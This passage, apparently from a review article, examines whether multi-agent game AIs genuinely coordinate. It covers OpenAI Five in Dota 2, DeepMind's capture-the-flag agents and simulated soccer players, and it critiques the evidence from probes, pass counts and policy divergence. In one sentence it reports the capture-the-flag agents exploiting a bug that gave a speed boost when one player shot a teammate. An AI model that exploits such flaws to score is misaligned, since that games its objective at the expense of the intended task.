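The heroes' early habit of crowding into one lane was a kind of coordination, since all five had settled on the same place. To break it up, the researchers gave each hero a random lane assignment that lasted from the start of a training game until a randomly chosen time. The penalty for straying was 0.15 per second, so seven seconds in the wrong lane brought a slightly larger penalty than dying. Each hero's inputs included all five assignments, so it also had information about where its teammates were supposed to be.

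The assignments pushed the heroes to try other arrangements, but after the later comparison Berner and colleagues concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary. The original problem could still have been real, since the assignments were already in use by June 2018 and the system changed a great deal afterwards. Other sources of variety, such as random starting strength for each hero, may have been enough to break up the group, or the heroes might have spread out eventually with more training. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that the final team's ability to spread out did not depend on being told where to go.

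### Predicting an attack from a hero's memory

A spectator can't tell whether heroes attacking a tower together prepared the attack or just happened to meet there. To look for preparation, Berner and colleagues attached small networks to the heroes' memories and trained them to predict whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. This training changed only the added networks, so it did not affect how the heroes played.

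Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, explain how the target for such a prediction works. It is close to 1 just before the event and shrinks with each decision that still separates the hero from it:

target = γⁿ, where γ = 1 − 1/900

Here n is the number of decisions until the event. For a tower that a hero will help destroy in one minute, n is 450 and the target is about 0.61. For one that the hero will help destroy in two minutes, the target is about 0.37. If the hero never takes part, the target is 0. A high output therefore means that the attack is likely to happen soon, so the output isn't an ordinary probability.

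In the first game against OG, Berner and colleagues compared the outputs for all five heroes. For several buildings, the outputs predicted that all five heroes would join the attack, and all five did. In a few cases, the outputs predicted that one or two heroes would not join, and those heroes were busy elsewhere on the map. The memories therefore contained information about which heroes would take part as well as where the team would attack.

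Raiman and colleagues followed attacks over time and report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. At one point in the first game, the outputs included the towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, the team was about to destroy those towers, and the outputs also included towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked after another 29 seconds.

The predictions also changed when opponents interfered. Two heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, began attacking a tower in the bottom lane, and the predictions that they would destroy it rose. When human players chased them away, the predictions fell back to zero. Half a minute later, the creeps destroyed the tower without them.

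Raiman and colleagues also tested the method on 1,000 games that OpenAI Five played against itself. Memories from versions with more training allowed correct predictions earlier. Although each training update traced errors back through only 16 decisions, or 2.1 seconds, the memories came to hold information about events much further away in time.

The result does not prove that the heroes shared a plan. A skilled spectator can often guess which tower a team will attack next, so the added networks may succeed because the memory describes the current situation well, even if it stores no decision about what to do. A stronger test would change the contents of a hero's memory and check whether the hero then attacked somewhere else.

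The agreement between the heroes' predictions also doesn't show whether they were responding to one another or only to the game. All five copies of the network receive almost the same inputs, so they would tend to make similar predictions even if they passed nothing to each other. That is still coordination, and it fits the account of one network processing one game from five positions.

### Results against human teams

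OpenAI Five's record against strong human players improved sharply over eight months:

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five highly ranked players, four with professional experience | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars, one game each | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
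| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

The two losses in late August were at The International, the annual world championship. Li and colleagues mistakenly say the victory over OG happened there too.

OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times as much training computation, mostly from training the same system for longer, and did not credit any new method of coordination. By April 2019 the system had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself. The version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost in August, although it had the advantage of playing under the rules it had trained with.

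Dota 2 teams normally take turns picking heroes before a match, and combinations that work well together have an advantage. OpenAI used the network's estimate of its chance of winning to rate all 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams. A program then chose each hero on the assumption that the human team would reply with its best pick. After OG's first choice, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%.

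OpenAI Five did not have this help in the one game it lost on 5 August, because the audience picked its heroes and deliberately chose a bad combination. OpenAI (2018) reported that the system estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began and lost after about 36 minutes.

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against the final version of OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%). Those wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. People often left when they were losing, and some left as soon as both sides had picked their heroes, but a small number probably left because of technical problems or for other reasons. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%.

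Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat OpenAI Five at least once, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games. Three others won three in a row. These repeated wins suggest that OpenAI Five had weaknesses that skilled opponents could exploit.

None of these results measures teamwork separately from individual skill. OpenAI Five receives the health, position and items of every visible unit at every decision, while a human has to click through menus to find some of this information. It also reacts in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the roughly 250 that Berner and colleagues give as typical for humans. A team with these advantages might beat a better-coordinated one. The final version of OpenAI Five could also play beside humans, although it had trained only with copies of itself.

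### Five-a-side games since 2019

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor after the public games. Honor of Kings, another five-a-side battle game, has since become a main setting for this research. Li and colleagues discuss both games in their 2025 review. They consider a single controller for the whole team typically impractical in real-time video games, because of delays and because each player needs to act independently. OpenAI Five largely avoided a single controller, although its copies pooled a small part of their calculations.

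*MOBA-VL* (September 2026) tried a different approach in real-time Honor of Kings matches. Its developers first built a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text, to commentate on matches. Such a model produces output too slowly to control a hero by itself, so they connected it to NitroGen, which chooses game actions, and let the two run at different speeds.

This agent learned from recordings of human play and from annotated livestreams, whereas OpenAI Five learned entirely by playing against itself. Any teamwork habits the agent picked up would therefore come from human players, and a human teammate might find them easier to follow than habits that copies of one network developed together. The agent averaged 45.50 over six criteria, compared with 37.17 for NitroGen alone and 39.33 for NitroGen with a general-purpose vision-language model. The average doesn't separate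 teamwork from the rest of the agent's play, so it is unclear whether the commentary model made the agent a better teammate.

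## How did the capture-the-flag agents coordinate from what each could see?

OpenAI Five's heroes receive nearly the same description of the match wherever they are. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a capture-the-flag system in 2018 and published the work in the journal *Science* in 2019. Its players share much less information. Two teammates in neighbouring rooms of a maze each receive a picture of only their own surroundings.

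### What each agent received

Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent the game's first-person view as a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, 15 times a second. The view spans 90 degrees, so the agent cannot see a teammate behind it. After each image, the agent picks one of 540 combinations of turning, tilting its view, walking, sidestepping, jumping and tagging. Apart from the image, it receives only game points, which its evolved reward table converts into reward. It has no message channel and learns only from its own matches.

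The full version of the agent keeps track of what it has seen using a fast memory layer that changes with every image, a slow layer that changes once every 5 to 20 images, and a separate store that the network can write to and read later. Once an agent had found the entrances to both bases on a new map, it mostly recalled memories from those entrances.

A program generated new mazes for the indoor matches and about a thousand landscapes for the outdoor ones. Two agents therefore couldn't settle on a rule such as "you take the north corridor", because the next maze might not have one. Any convention had to refer to things found on every map, such as the bases, the flags and the teammate.

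Some information reached both teammates. Each player's screen shows the status of the flags. Each network also takes its latest reward as an input, and that reward changes when a teammate picks up, returns or captures a flag. So an agent can get a sign that its teammate has taken the flag, even on the far side of the map. This sign comes from the game rather than the teammate, much like the referee's announcements that triggered Stone and Veloso's set-plays.

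Otherwise, as IEEE Spectrum pointed out, the agents couldn't tell what the others were seeing. So an agent that finds a dropped flag while its teammate is out of sight can't rely on the rule that the nearer agent goes to it.

Unequal views can also be useful, because they make players with the same policy behave differently. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) studies a simpler game on a network of points, in which all the defenders follow one hand-written rule and send no messages. If the rule is to head for the nearest attacker, two defenders standing together with a full view of the map will chase the same one. If a planner hides part of the map from one of them before the match, that defender may chase a different attacker or guard a narrow passage. Choosing the hidden parts well reduced the expected number of captures from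 1 to 0 on a small grid and from 2 to 0 on a street map with 200 points. DeepMind's agents had no such planner and had to learn to divide the work themselves.

### Thirty possible teammates

For each training match, the program picked one agent at random from the population of 30, drew three different ones to join it, and split the four into two teams at random. The draw favoured agents of similar skill. If p is the estimated chance that the first agent would beat another, the other agent's weight in the draw was proportional to:

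exp(−18 × (p − ½)²)

An evenly matched agent was therefore about 90 times as likely to join as one that was almost certain to lose.

Changing teammates discourages habits that suit only one of them. Suppose a habit raises an agent's reward by 3 points per match with one teammate but lowers it by 0.2 with each of the other 28. If the agent always played with that one teammate, training would strengthen the habit. If all 29 teammates were equally likely, the habit would lower the agent's reward by about 0.09 points per match on average, so training would weaken it. The agent could keep such a habit only if it could recognise that teammate from the way the teammate played and use the habit only then.

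Fixed pairs had also caused a simpler problem. In *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players* (Lu, 2019), Max Jaderberg said that one member of a fixed duo could become "a freeloader" and sit in a corner doing nothing. A strong teammate can hide this because the pair still wins. When teammates change, the freeloader's teams lose more often than others, and a copy of a better agent eventually replaces it.

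But this copying also reduces variety. Training lasted about 450,000 games, so an agent could copy a stronger one's network hundreds of times. Suppose a strong agent always leaves its base by the left-hand door. Its copies start with the same habit, although each then learns separately. If the habit spreads to all 30 agents, random pairing no longer discourages it, because every possible teammate expects it. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse among the limitations of their method.

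The agents did not depend entirely on habits shared only within their own population. In evaluation matches, their teammates also included scripted bots, humans and agents from other training runs, and they still won more often than the human players. They coped with teams of up to four, although they had trained only in pairs.

### What the agents knew about each other

To find out what information an agent's memory contained, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Did I see my teammate recently?" and "Do I have the flag?". They asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 features in all. For each feature they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies every number in the agent's memory by a weight and adds up the results:

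probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the numbers in the memory, and training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b. Because the probe only computes a weighted sum, it can't do much computation itself. If its output is correct, the memory must already hold the information in a fairly direct form.

The researchers trained the probes on 4.5 million game situations and tested them on separate matches, using a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfectly separating "yes" from "no" scores 100%. Probes for whether both flags were on the ground away from their bases scored 91% on the full agent's memory, against 70% for an agent trained by self-play on Quake's standard points. During training, information about the agent's own base appeared first, followed by information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later by information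 about the teammate's situation.

The clearest result about teammates was a single artificial neuron, one number in the agent's memory, that was active when the teammate held the flag and inactive otherwise. To find such neurons, the researchers looked for the neuron and cut-off that best separated "yes" from "no" on a question such as whether the teammate had the flag. They counted a neuron as selective only if it was right more than 97% of the time over 100 matches. The full agent had four selective neurons, and the self-play agent had two. After 45,000 training games, the information about whether the teammate had the flag was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games one neuron was enough.

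An agent could tell that its teammate had the flag from the screen or from its own reward, so a neuron that tracks this doesn't show that the agent could work out what its teammate was seeing or planning. The researchers traced which pixels most affected a similar neuron, for an opponent holding the flag. In one sequence, the most important pixels were those showing the flag carrier, then both opponents, and finally, after the carrier had been tagged, the on-screen display. The teammate neuron could still be useful for teamwork, since an agent whose teammate has the flag might do better to clear the way home than to look for the flag. The researchers did not switch this neuron off to see whether the agent played differently.

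### From following to splitting up

Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for behaviours they had not defined in advance. They cut matches into two-second pieces and described each moment with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the teammate was visible and who had each flag. A neural network compressed each piece into a short list of numbers, and a program sorted these lists into 32 groups. The researchers could then recognise some of the groups as familiar tactics and count how often they occurred at different stages of training.

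Waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear became common early in training. Following a teammate became very common midway through, then mostly disappeared. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) explain in *Capture the Flag* that this decline came as the agents learned to cooperate "in a more complementary manner". The agents defended their home base more again towards the end, as the evolved penalty for an opponent's capture grew.

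Following a teammate is probably the easiest way to coordinate when each player has a narrow view, because only the follower needs to see the other. If an opponent tags a teammate carrying the flag, the follower can pick the flag up at once. Splitting up lets a pair attack and defend at the same time, but each agent then has to act without seeing what the other is doing.

The published counts don't quite prove that the agents divided the work, because they measure how often an agent defended, not whether its teammate was attacking at the time. If two agents each defended 30% of the time and ignored each other, exactly one would be defending 42% of the time and both would be defending 9% of the time. If they were dividing the work, both would defend at once less than 9% of the time. Counting what the two agents did at the same moments would show whether they did.

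Waiting in the enemy base is better evidence of coordination. After one agent carries the flag home and scores, the flag reappears in the opponents' base, where a waiting teammate can take it immediately. In *DeepMind’s Gamer AI is Better At Co-op Mode Than Human Players*, Tangermann quotes Jaderberg as saying that this "is only possible if it is relying on its teammates". Waiting does depend on others, since it is much less useful if nobody else returns the flag or scores. But the agent may only have learned that flags tend to appear in that room.

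The agents also exploited a bug that gave a speed boost when a player shot a teammate in the back, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Is Learning Teamwork by Dominating in Multiplayer Video Games*. The trick takes two players, but they can do it out of a habit that training has rewarded, without planning it.

Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who was not involved in the project, doubted that the agents were collaborating in the human sense. PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* reports his objection that each agent responds individually to what it observes, while human players can check in with each other. The agents did work as he described, so they could not settle a misunderstanding by asking each other.

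### Searching a maze together

Opponents make it hard to see how much two teammates help each other, so Jaderberg and colleagues also tested pairs in a version of the game without any. In this game, called fetch, two copies of the same agent collect as many flags as they can in an unfamiliar maze. None of the agents below had trained on it:

| Agent | Average flags per match |
|---|---|
| Trained by self-play on Quake's standard points | 9 |
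| Trained in a population on Quake's standard points | 14 |
| Trained in a population with evolved rewards | 23 |
| Full agent, which also has the slow memory layer and the store | 37 |

Scripted bots collected 14. Jaderberg and colleagues report that the full agent captured flags more efficiently because it had learned a strategy for coordinating movement through the maze, which the simpler versions had not. After training on fetch alone, the version without the slow layer collected 30, still fewer than the full agent collected with no practice at fetch.

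The scores reflect both teamwork and navigation. An agent with a better memory gets lost less often, so it would collect more flags even if it ignored its teammate. Comparing each pair with one agent playing fetch alone would help separate the effect of teamwork from that of navigation. Two agents searching independently should collect at most about twice as many flags as one, but a pair that took turns waiting and carrying might collect more.

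### Two professionals with a map

DeepMind asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in the agents. The testers played as a team against two agents and could talk to each other freely.

In the first test, every match took place on the same complex map, which the agents had not trained on. The testers played exploratory games to learn and map the agents' preferred routes. They then planned captures that avoided those routes and talked precisely to each other to time their moves. After six hours of practice, the testers were winning consistently. IEEE Spectrum reported that this result appeared only in a supplementary document, not in the *Science* paper.

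In the second test, each match had a newly generated map. The testers never found a strategy that won consistently. Even after twelve hours of practice, they won 25% of the games and drew 6.3%, so the agents won almost 69%.

The agents chose routes predictably enough for people to learn the pattern. Their networks were fixed during the study, so they could not learn from losing and kept to the same pattern even when it stopped working. A human team beaten several times along the same corridor would probably try another. Switching to a new map after five minutes protected the agents by making the testers' notes useless, although the agents' more general habits presumably stayed the same.

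The testers could talk in both tests but won consistently in only one, so talking wasn't enough by itself. On the fixed map, what they had learned about the agents' routes gave them something useful to talk about. We can't tell how much the talking added, because the testers never tried the fixed map in silence. Two players who had studied the same drawings might have agreed on a plan before the match and done nearly as well without talking during it. The study also can't show whether a message channel would have kept the agents from losing. They might have used it to warn each other, or they might have kept taking the same routes.

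The testers also may not have exploited the agents' teamwork. A preferred route can be one player's habit, and avoiding it would work even against two agents that coordinated perfectly.

The agents' success on changing maps doesn't by itself show how well they worked together, because they were also faster and more accurate than people. They typically tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after it came into view, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their attempts hit, compared with 48% for humans. When the researchers cut the agents' accuracy to 40% by discarding some of their successful tags, the agents still won about 90% of their games against scripted bots. For the 2019 version of the paper, the researchers trained agents that received every image 267 milliseconds late. The testers won 30% of their games against these agents, compared with 21% for strong human players and 12%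 for intermediate ones. The testers' lead over the strong players could come from practice, talking to each other or individual skill.

### First-person teams since 2019

DeepMind extended its methods to full Quake III maps and other game modes in 2019. Much of the later work on first-person teams gives the players more shared information or has one program control all of them.

Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, trained a network on 123 hours of professional matches. In their version of the game, one team guards a bomb for 40 seconds while the other tries to defuse it. The trained players move more like humans than scripted bots do, and they show simple teamwork. However, a single network receives every player's position and controls both teams' movements, so no player has to guess what a teammate can see. *Agents Play Thousands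 of 3D Video Games* (2025) describes teams that follow behaviour trees, which are sets of decision rules. After repeated refinement aimed at coordination, these teams positioned themselves together, gave each other covering fire and took on separate roles, though the paper describes the improvement only qualitatively.

A first-person view can contain useful clues about a player's teammates. Wang, Hans and Ustun (2025), in *X-Ego*, collected 124 hours of video from 45 professional-level matches of Counter-Strike 2, with all the players' views synchronised. They trained a network to give similar internal descriptions to what teammates see at the same moment, and different ones to views from other teams or times. They then gave it one player's view, with the corner map covered, and had it predict which of 23 areas contained teammates or opponents. The extra training made its predictions more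 accurate. However, the network only processed video and never had to act on its predictions.

Agents can fight well individually and still lose as a team. For *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (June 2026), Hösch, Sestini and colleagues built a two-against-two shooting game that a team wins by holding a zone for eight seconds. Two agents trained from start to finish on their own local measurements were the best fighters, with about two kills for every death, but they won only 16.8% of their games against hand-written rules and 19.2% against a team directed by a language model. The language model received the state of the whole game and, twice a second, instructed each player to move to the zone, hold it, fight or retreat. The hand-written team also shared information, through a common memory that stopped both players from taking the same role.

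The experiment doesn't show that the agents lost because each had only its own view. They rarely picked up health, and they spent half their training against a simple team that did not coordinate. They also trained for 30 million steps, while DeepMind's agents trained for two billion. Human teams beat each of the three systems in most games, losing 25.6% of games to the team directed by the language model, 13.3% to the hand-written rules and 1.1% to the agents that had only their own views.

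## How can teamwork be told apart from good individual play in simulated soccer?

Suppose one soccer player always kicks the ball hard towards the opponents' goal, and its teammate always runs towards that goal. Some of the kicks will reach the teammate and be counted as passes, although neither player took any notice of the other.

A team can win through good individual play alone, so researchers have counted events that seem to need two players, such as long passes. They have also moved one player and checked whether its teammate then acted differently.

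### Counting passes

Liu and colleagues studied a two-a-side game in which players have no message channel. They count a pass when one player kicks the ball and a teammate kicks it next, and an interception when an opponent kicks it next, regardless of what the players intended.

Luck alone produces many passes by this definition. Suppose someone other than the kicker reaches the ball next, and the other three players are equally likely to do so. One is a teammate and two are opponents, so there will be, on average, one pass for every two interceptions.

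The overall rates of passes and interceptions stayed flat throughout training, but passes over more than 10 metres became much more common. Interceptions over that distance stayed flat, and by the end long passes were as frequent as long interceptions. Luck alone would give one pass for every two interceptions. Harder kicking can't fully explain the change, because it should have produced more long interceptions too. But the players could have achieved this without watching each other, if they had learned to kick upfield when they had the ball and wait upfield when they didn't.

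Liu and colleagues also measured how often teammates were at least 5 metres apart on a 24-by-18-metre field. This fell at first, as both players ran after the ball, and later rose. Spreading out is useful in soccer, but a player can do it by staying in one part of the field regardless of what its teammate does.

In *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021) used the same counts in the same game, again without messages. They trained players first alone, then one against one, and finally in pairs. The opponents in the last stage were two players from the one-against-one stage. Each had inputs for one opponent and none for its teammate, so neither could pass to the other on purpose. Their passing rate is therefore a useful baseline.

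By the end of training, the new team made more passes than these opponents, including more over 10 metres. Some of the difference may be due to individual skill, because the new team had an extra stage of training, all of it against these opponents. Training a second team in the same way, but with teammates hidden from each other, would have separated the effects of teamwork and individual skill.

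The teams that Samtani and colleagues trained did not pass more when they spread out more. They also moved towards the ball faster as they passed more, whereas the players that Liu and colleagues trained ran at the ball less as they made more long passes. Neither spreading out nor chasing the ball less reliably shows that a team is passing more, let alone passing on purpose.

### Changing what the player sees

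A more direct test is to change the teammate's position and nothing else. Liu and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind, which they called counterfactual policy divergence. It works as follows:

1. Take a moment from a match and note the probability that the player's policy gives to each action.
2. Replace the teammate's position in the player's input with another possible position, leaving the ball, the goals and the opponents where they were.
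3. Calculate the new probabilities and measure how far they have moved from the old ones.
4. Do this with ten different positions at every moment.

The distance in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If o is the original input and o′ the changed one, it is:

D = Σ π(a | o′) × ln [π(a | o′) / π(a | o)]

The sum runs over all the actions a. These soccer players choose from a continuous range of actions, so for them the sum becomes an integral. Suppose a player can only go for the ball or stay back, and originally does so with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If moving the teammate changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is about 0.03. If it reverses them, to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.83.

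The divergence is exactly zero for a player that ignores its teammate's position, no matter how well it positions itself or how many of its kicks reach the teammate. The measure can therefore detect whether a player takes its teammate's position into account, which the counts can't.

The ball's position had a strong effect on the players from early in training. The effect of the other players' positions levelled off at first, then began to grow after about 5 billion steps, when the players also began to spread out and run less directly at the ball. The teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's, especially between 5 and 20 billion steps. Learning to avoid collisions doesn't explain this effect, because players could move through one another in this game.

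Liu and colleagues could calculate the measure only for players without memory. A player with memory acts on everything it has seen so far. If the experimenter suddenly moves its teammate from the left wing to the right, its memory still holds information about a teammate on the left. It might then be reacting to the new position or to the impossible jump. The researchers therefore used a version of their agent without memory, which was not the version that won their tournament.

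A large divergence doesn't show that the player's reaction helps the team. A player that runs to whichever side its teammate is on, and gets in the way, would also produce a large divergence.

### A staged pass

Liu and colleagues therefore also set up a situation where passing should help. One player starts with the ball, and both opponents stand in front of it in the middle of the field. The teammate starts on either the left or the right. They tested two versions of the same agent, one from early in training and one from much later. Over 100 episodes, they counted passes and interceptions in the first 100 steps, or five seconds.

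| Version of the agent | Teammate's starting side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 billion steps | One side | 0 | 100 |
| After 5 billion steps | The other side | 31 | 90 |
| After 80 billion steps | One side | 76 | 24 |
| After 80 billion steps | The other side | 56 | 27 |

An episode can contain several events, which is why 31 passes and 90 interceptions add up to more than 100.

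According to Liu and colleagues, the early version always tried to dribble the ball itself, wherever its teammate was. It still completed 31 passes on one side, so a fair number of passes can occur when the player with the ball isn't trying to pass.

The later version passed often on both sides. A fixed habit of kicking to the right could explain frequent passes on one side but not on both, unless the teammate ran across to collect the ball. So at least one of the two players was probably responding to the other, though the pass counts don't show which. In one recorded run, the first player passed to its teammate and got the ball straight back, like human players in a one-two.

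The difference between the early and late versions is less informative, because the late version was better at everything. It could control the ball and kick it accurately, and these skills would have raised the number of passes even if it had responded to its teammate no more than before.

### Teaching humanoids to play

The players in that game were little more than balls with arms. Liu, Lever and colleagues gave their players human-shaped bodies with 56 controllable joint movements in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021; published in *Science Robotics* in August 2022). A humanoid player first has to learn to stand up and run, so better results could easily come from better movement rather than better teamwork.

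Training had three stages:

1. Players learned to move by imitating an hour and 45 minutes of motion recordings from human footballers. This produced a controller that turns a short-term intention, expressed as 60 numbers, into movements of the joints.
2. They then practised four drills alone: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant point.
3. Finally, they played two against two in populations of 16. Training discouraged them from departing too far from the skills they had learned in the drills.

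No drill included a teammate, so although the players could practice kicking the ball to a distant point, they could learn only in matches when to pass and where a teammate would be. The final stage took six weeks, or 80 billion steps, and the researchers repeated it with three separate populations.

The players could not send each other messages or access each other's actions or inputs. Each observed the ball, the goals and the other players' hands, feet and hips from its own position. The two players on a team were always copies of the same agent, so they had the same learned habits.

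At first they learned to run, get up and chase the ball, and after about a day they began to play more as a team:

| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour (1 means the two never crowd the ball) | Falling during the first day | Over 0.85 |
| Passes that travelled over 10 metres | Under 20% after one day | About 40% |
| Effect of the ball's position, compared with the teammate's | 40 times as large after five hours | Less than 5 times as large |
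| First kicks towards the teammate's side in a staged test | Under 50% | 60% |

The policy divergence in the third row is the same measure as before, although these players had memory. To avoid the problem of a contradictory past, Liu and colleagues calculated it only at the first moment of a match, with the player's memory in a random starting state. The result therefore measures how a player responds to its teammate's position at the start of a match, not during a long attack.

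Unlike the players in the earlier game, humanoid players can also knock each other over, so some of the teammate's growing effect may come from a player learning to keep out of its way.

### Dividing the work

The researchers defined division of labour as:

1 − (share of time when both teammates are within 2 metres of the ball) / (share of time when at least one is)

If at least one player is near the ball 60% of the time and both are there 9% of the time, the score is 1 − 9/60 = 0.85. A score this high doesn't by itself show coordination, because it also depends on how often the players go near the ball. Two players who ignore each other would also score 0.85 if each were independently near the ball 26% of the time, since both would be there about 7% of the time and at least one about 45% of the time.

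A score of 0.85 is impressive only if the team usually has a player near the ball. Liu and colleagues found that crowding fell a lot during training, while the share of time with at least one player near the ball stayed high. This makes it more likely that the players were dividing the work.

The training rewards also encouraged this division. A player earned a shaping reward for moving towards the ball only when it was the closest player on its team, so its teammate got no such reward for joining the chase. The reward can't be the whole explanation, since the players still crowded the ball during the first day of training. But it does mean that they didn't learn to let the nearer player go entirely through winning and losing.

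### Waiting in a good place

Human teams use a statistic called off-ball scoring opportunity to judge players who don't have the ball. For each point on the field, a model multiplies three probabilities: that the ball goes there, that the player controls it, and that a shot from there scores. A player in front of an open goal gets a low value if no pass can reach them, and so does a player who is easy to reach but far from goal.

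Liu and colleagues calculated this value for the player who received a pass, using the situation at the moment of the kick. It rose significantly during training, although no reward was based on it. Receivers were increasingly getting the ball in places where they might score.

The statistic uses estimates of the players' speed and their chance of scoring from each distance, made separately for every stage of training. A player could therefore stand in the same place as before and get a higher value because it had become faster or better at shooting. Even a real improvement in positioning could come from learning which areas usually lead to goals. The statistic describes a good formation and the passes that reach it, but a player can move into a good position without responding to what its teammate is doing.

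### Which way does the passer kick?

The humanoid study also stages a pass, in a version that separates the passer's part from the receiver's. The passer starts deep in its own half with the ball nearby. The receiver starts near the halfway line, on the left or right wing with equal probability, and two defenders start in the middle. The score is 1 if the passer's first forward touch sends the ball towards the receiver's side, and 0 if it sends the ball towards the other side. If a defender touches the ball or the passer kicks it backwards before that touch, the score is ½.

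The test covers only the direction of this first forward touch, so a receiver can't improve the score by running after a bad kick. A passer that ignores the receiver will average 50%, even if it strongly prefers one side, because the receiver is on that side only half the time.

The trained passers reached 60%, which is good evidence that the receiver's position affected the kick, though the effect was modest. The 76 and 56 passes in the earlier study are harder to credit to the kicker alone, because the receiver could help by moving to the ball.

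Early in training, the score fell below 50%, so the passers were responding to their teammate by kicking away from it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the players were still uncoordinated and keeping out of each other's way. Policy divergence would count kicking away as influence, just as it counts a good pass. The staged test is more useful because it also shows whether the passer kicks toward its teammate or away from it.

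The researchers then looked at each player's value network, the part of the training system that estimates future reward. They calculated how the estimated chance of scoring correlated with the ball heading for the receiver's wing. The correlation was negative for roughly the first ten hours and ended between 0.2 and 0.4 for both players. The system had therefore learned that getting the ball to a teammate could lead to a goal. However, the value network only guides training and doesn't choose the player's actions, so this result is weaker evidence about the player's behaviour than the direction of its kicks.

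### Information about the teammate

The humanoid study also used linear probes, as Jaderberg and colleagues had done with capture the flag. A probe applied to a player's memory predicted whether the player's teammate was the closest to the ball with 84% accuracy, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. A probe applied to the player's raw inputs from five consecutive moments was only 62% accurate. The network had evidently computed this information and stored it in a form that a linear probe could read more easily. A player could use it to decide whether to go for the ball.

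By contrast, accuracy in telling whether the teammate had fallen over was 87% from the raw inputs and 79% from the network's memory, so the network had made this fact harder to read. This is a little surprising, because a player whose teammate is on the ground is temporarily alone. Perhaps teammates got up so quickly that a fall rarely mattered.

Stronger agents also tended to pass more often and over longer distances. Liu and colleagues tested whether encouraging teamwork would make players stronger by training other populations with two extra rewards, one for kicking towards a teammate and one for covering more of the field. These teams played reasonably well but were generally weaker than the standard ones. Most of their behaviour statistics hardly changed, but the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly on average. The link between passing and strength may therefore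 exist partly because good players are better at everything, including passing.

### Eleven against eleven

Google Research Football is a simulator for full teams in which a player chooses ready-made actions such as sprinting or making a short pass. This makes it clearer what counts as a pass, but a player could still choose to pass whenever an opponent comes close, regardless of where its teammates are.

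In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained ten outfield players for the full game, while a simple program controlled the goalkeeper. Each player acts separately and sends no messages. Its input of 268 numbers covers the ball, its teammates, its opponents and the state of the match, so teammates have a lot of information in common, as the heroes in Dota 2 do. Each player also receives its own player number.

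The team learned from goals, which were very rare at first, so training began with weak opponents and with players placed close to the opponents' goal. The difficulty rose through ten levels. After that, the team played against a growing collection of its own earlier versions. Training took about 40 days on hundreds of processors.

The algorithm also treated the ten players' actions as one joint action. It multiplied the probabilities of the individual actions, as in the formula for two players without a channel, and adjusted the product as a whole. Lin and colleagues believe this encourages better coordination than adjusting each player separately, and the joint method performed better in their experiments.

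TiZero raised win rates by over 30% compared with earlier systems and ranked first on a public platform for the game in October 2022. Lin and colleagues attribute its success to more coordinated play, including more passes and more assists (passes that lead to goals). Both numbers would also rise if every player became more skilful, because a team that keeps the ball for longer has more chances to pass, and a team with better finishers turns more of its passes into assists.

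A good formation is even weaker evidence of teamwork because the network receives each player's number as input. It can learn that player 7 stays on the right and player 4 stays back. Ten players could hold an excellent formation this way without reacting to one another. A better test would be to move one player out of position and check whether a teammate covers the gap.

### Training players to be predictable

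Another approach is to build in something that resembles coordination and see whether the team improves. In *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Roy, Barde and colleagues tried two ways of doing this without a message channel.

In the first method, TeamReg, each agent learns to predict its teammates' actions from its own view and to act as its teammates predict. The second, CoachReg, adds a coach during training, which is a network that sees what all the agents see and selects one of several modes. Each mode switches on a different part of the agents' networks. The agents learn to select the same mode from their own views, and the researchers remove the coach before testing.

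They compared both with MADDPG, a standard method that uses all the agents' information during training, on four small tasks. The scores are average returns, which are comparable only within a row:

| Task | MADDPG | With TeamReg | With CoachReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out to cover landmarks | 159 | 216 | 210 |
| Bounce a ball off a shared spring | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Reach separate landmarks while tied together | 18.1 | 8.8 | 31.1 |
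| Chase prey | 834 | 917 | 949 |

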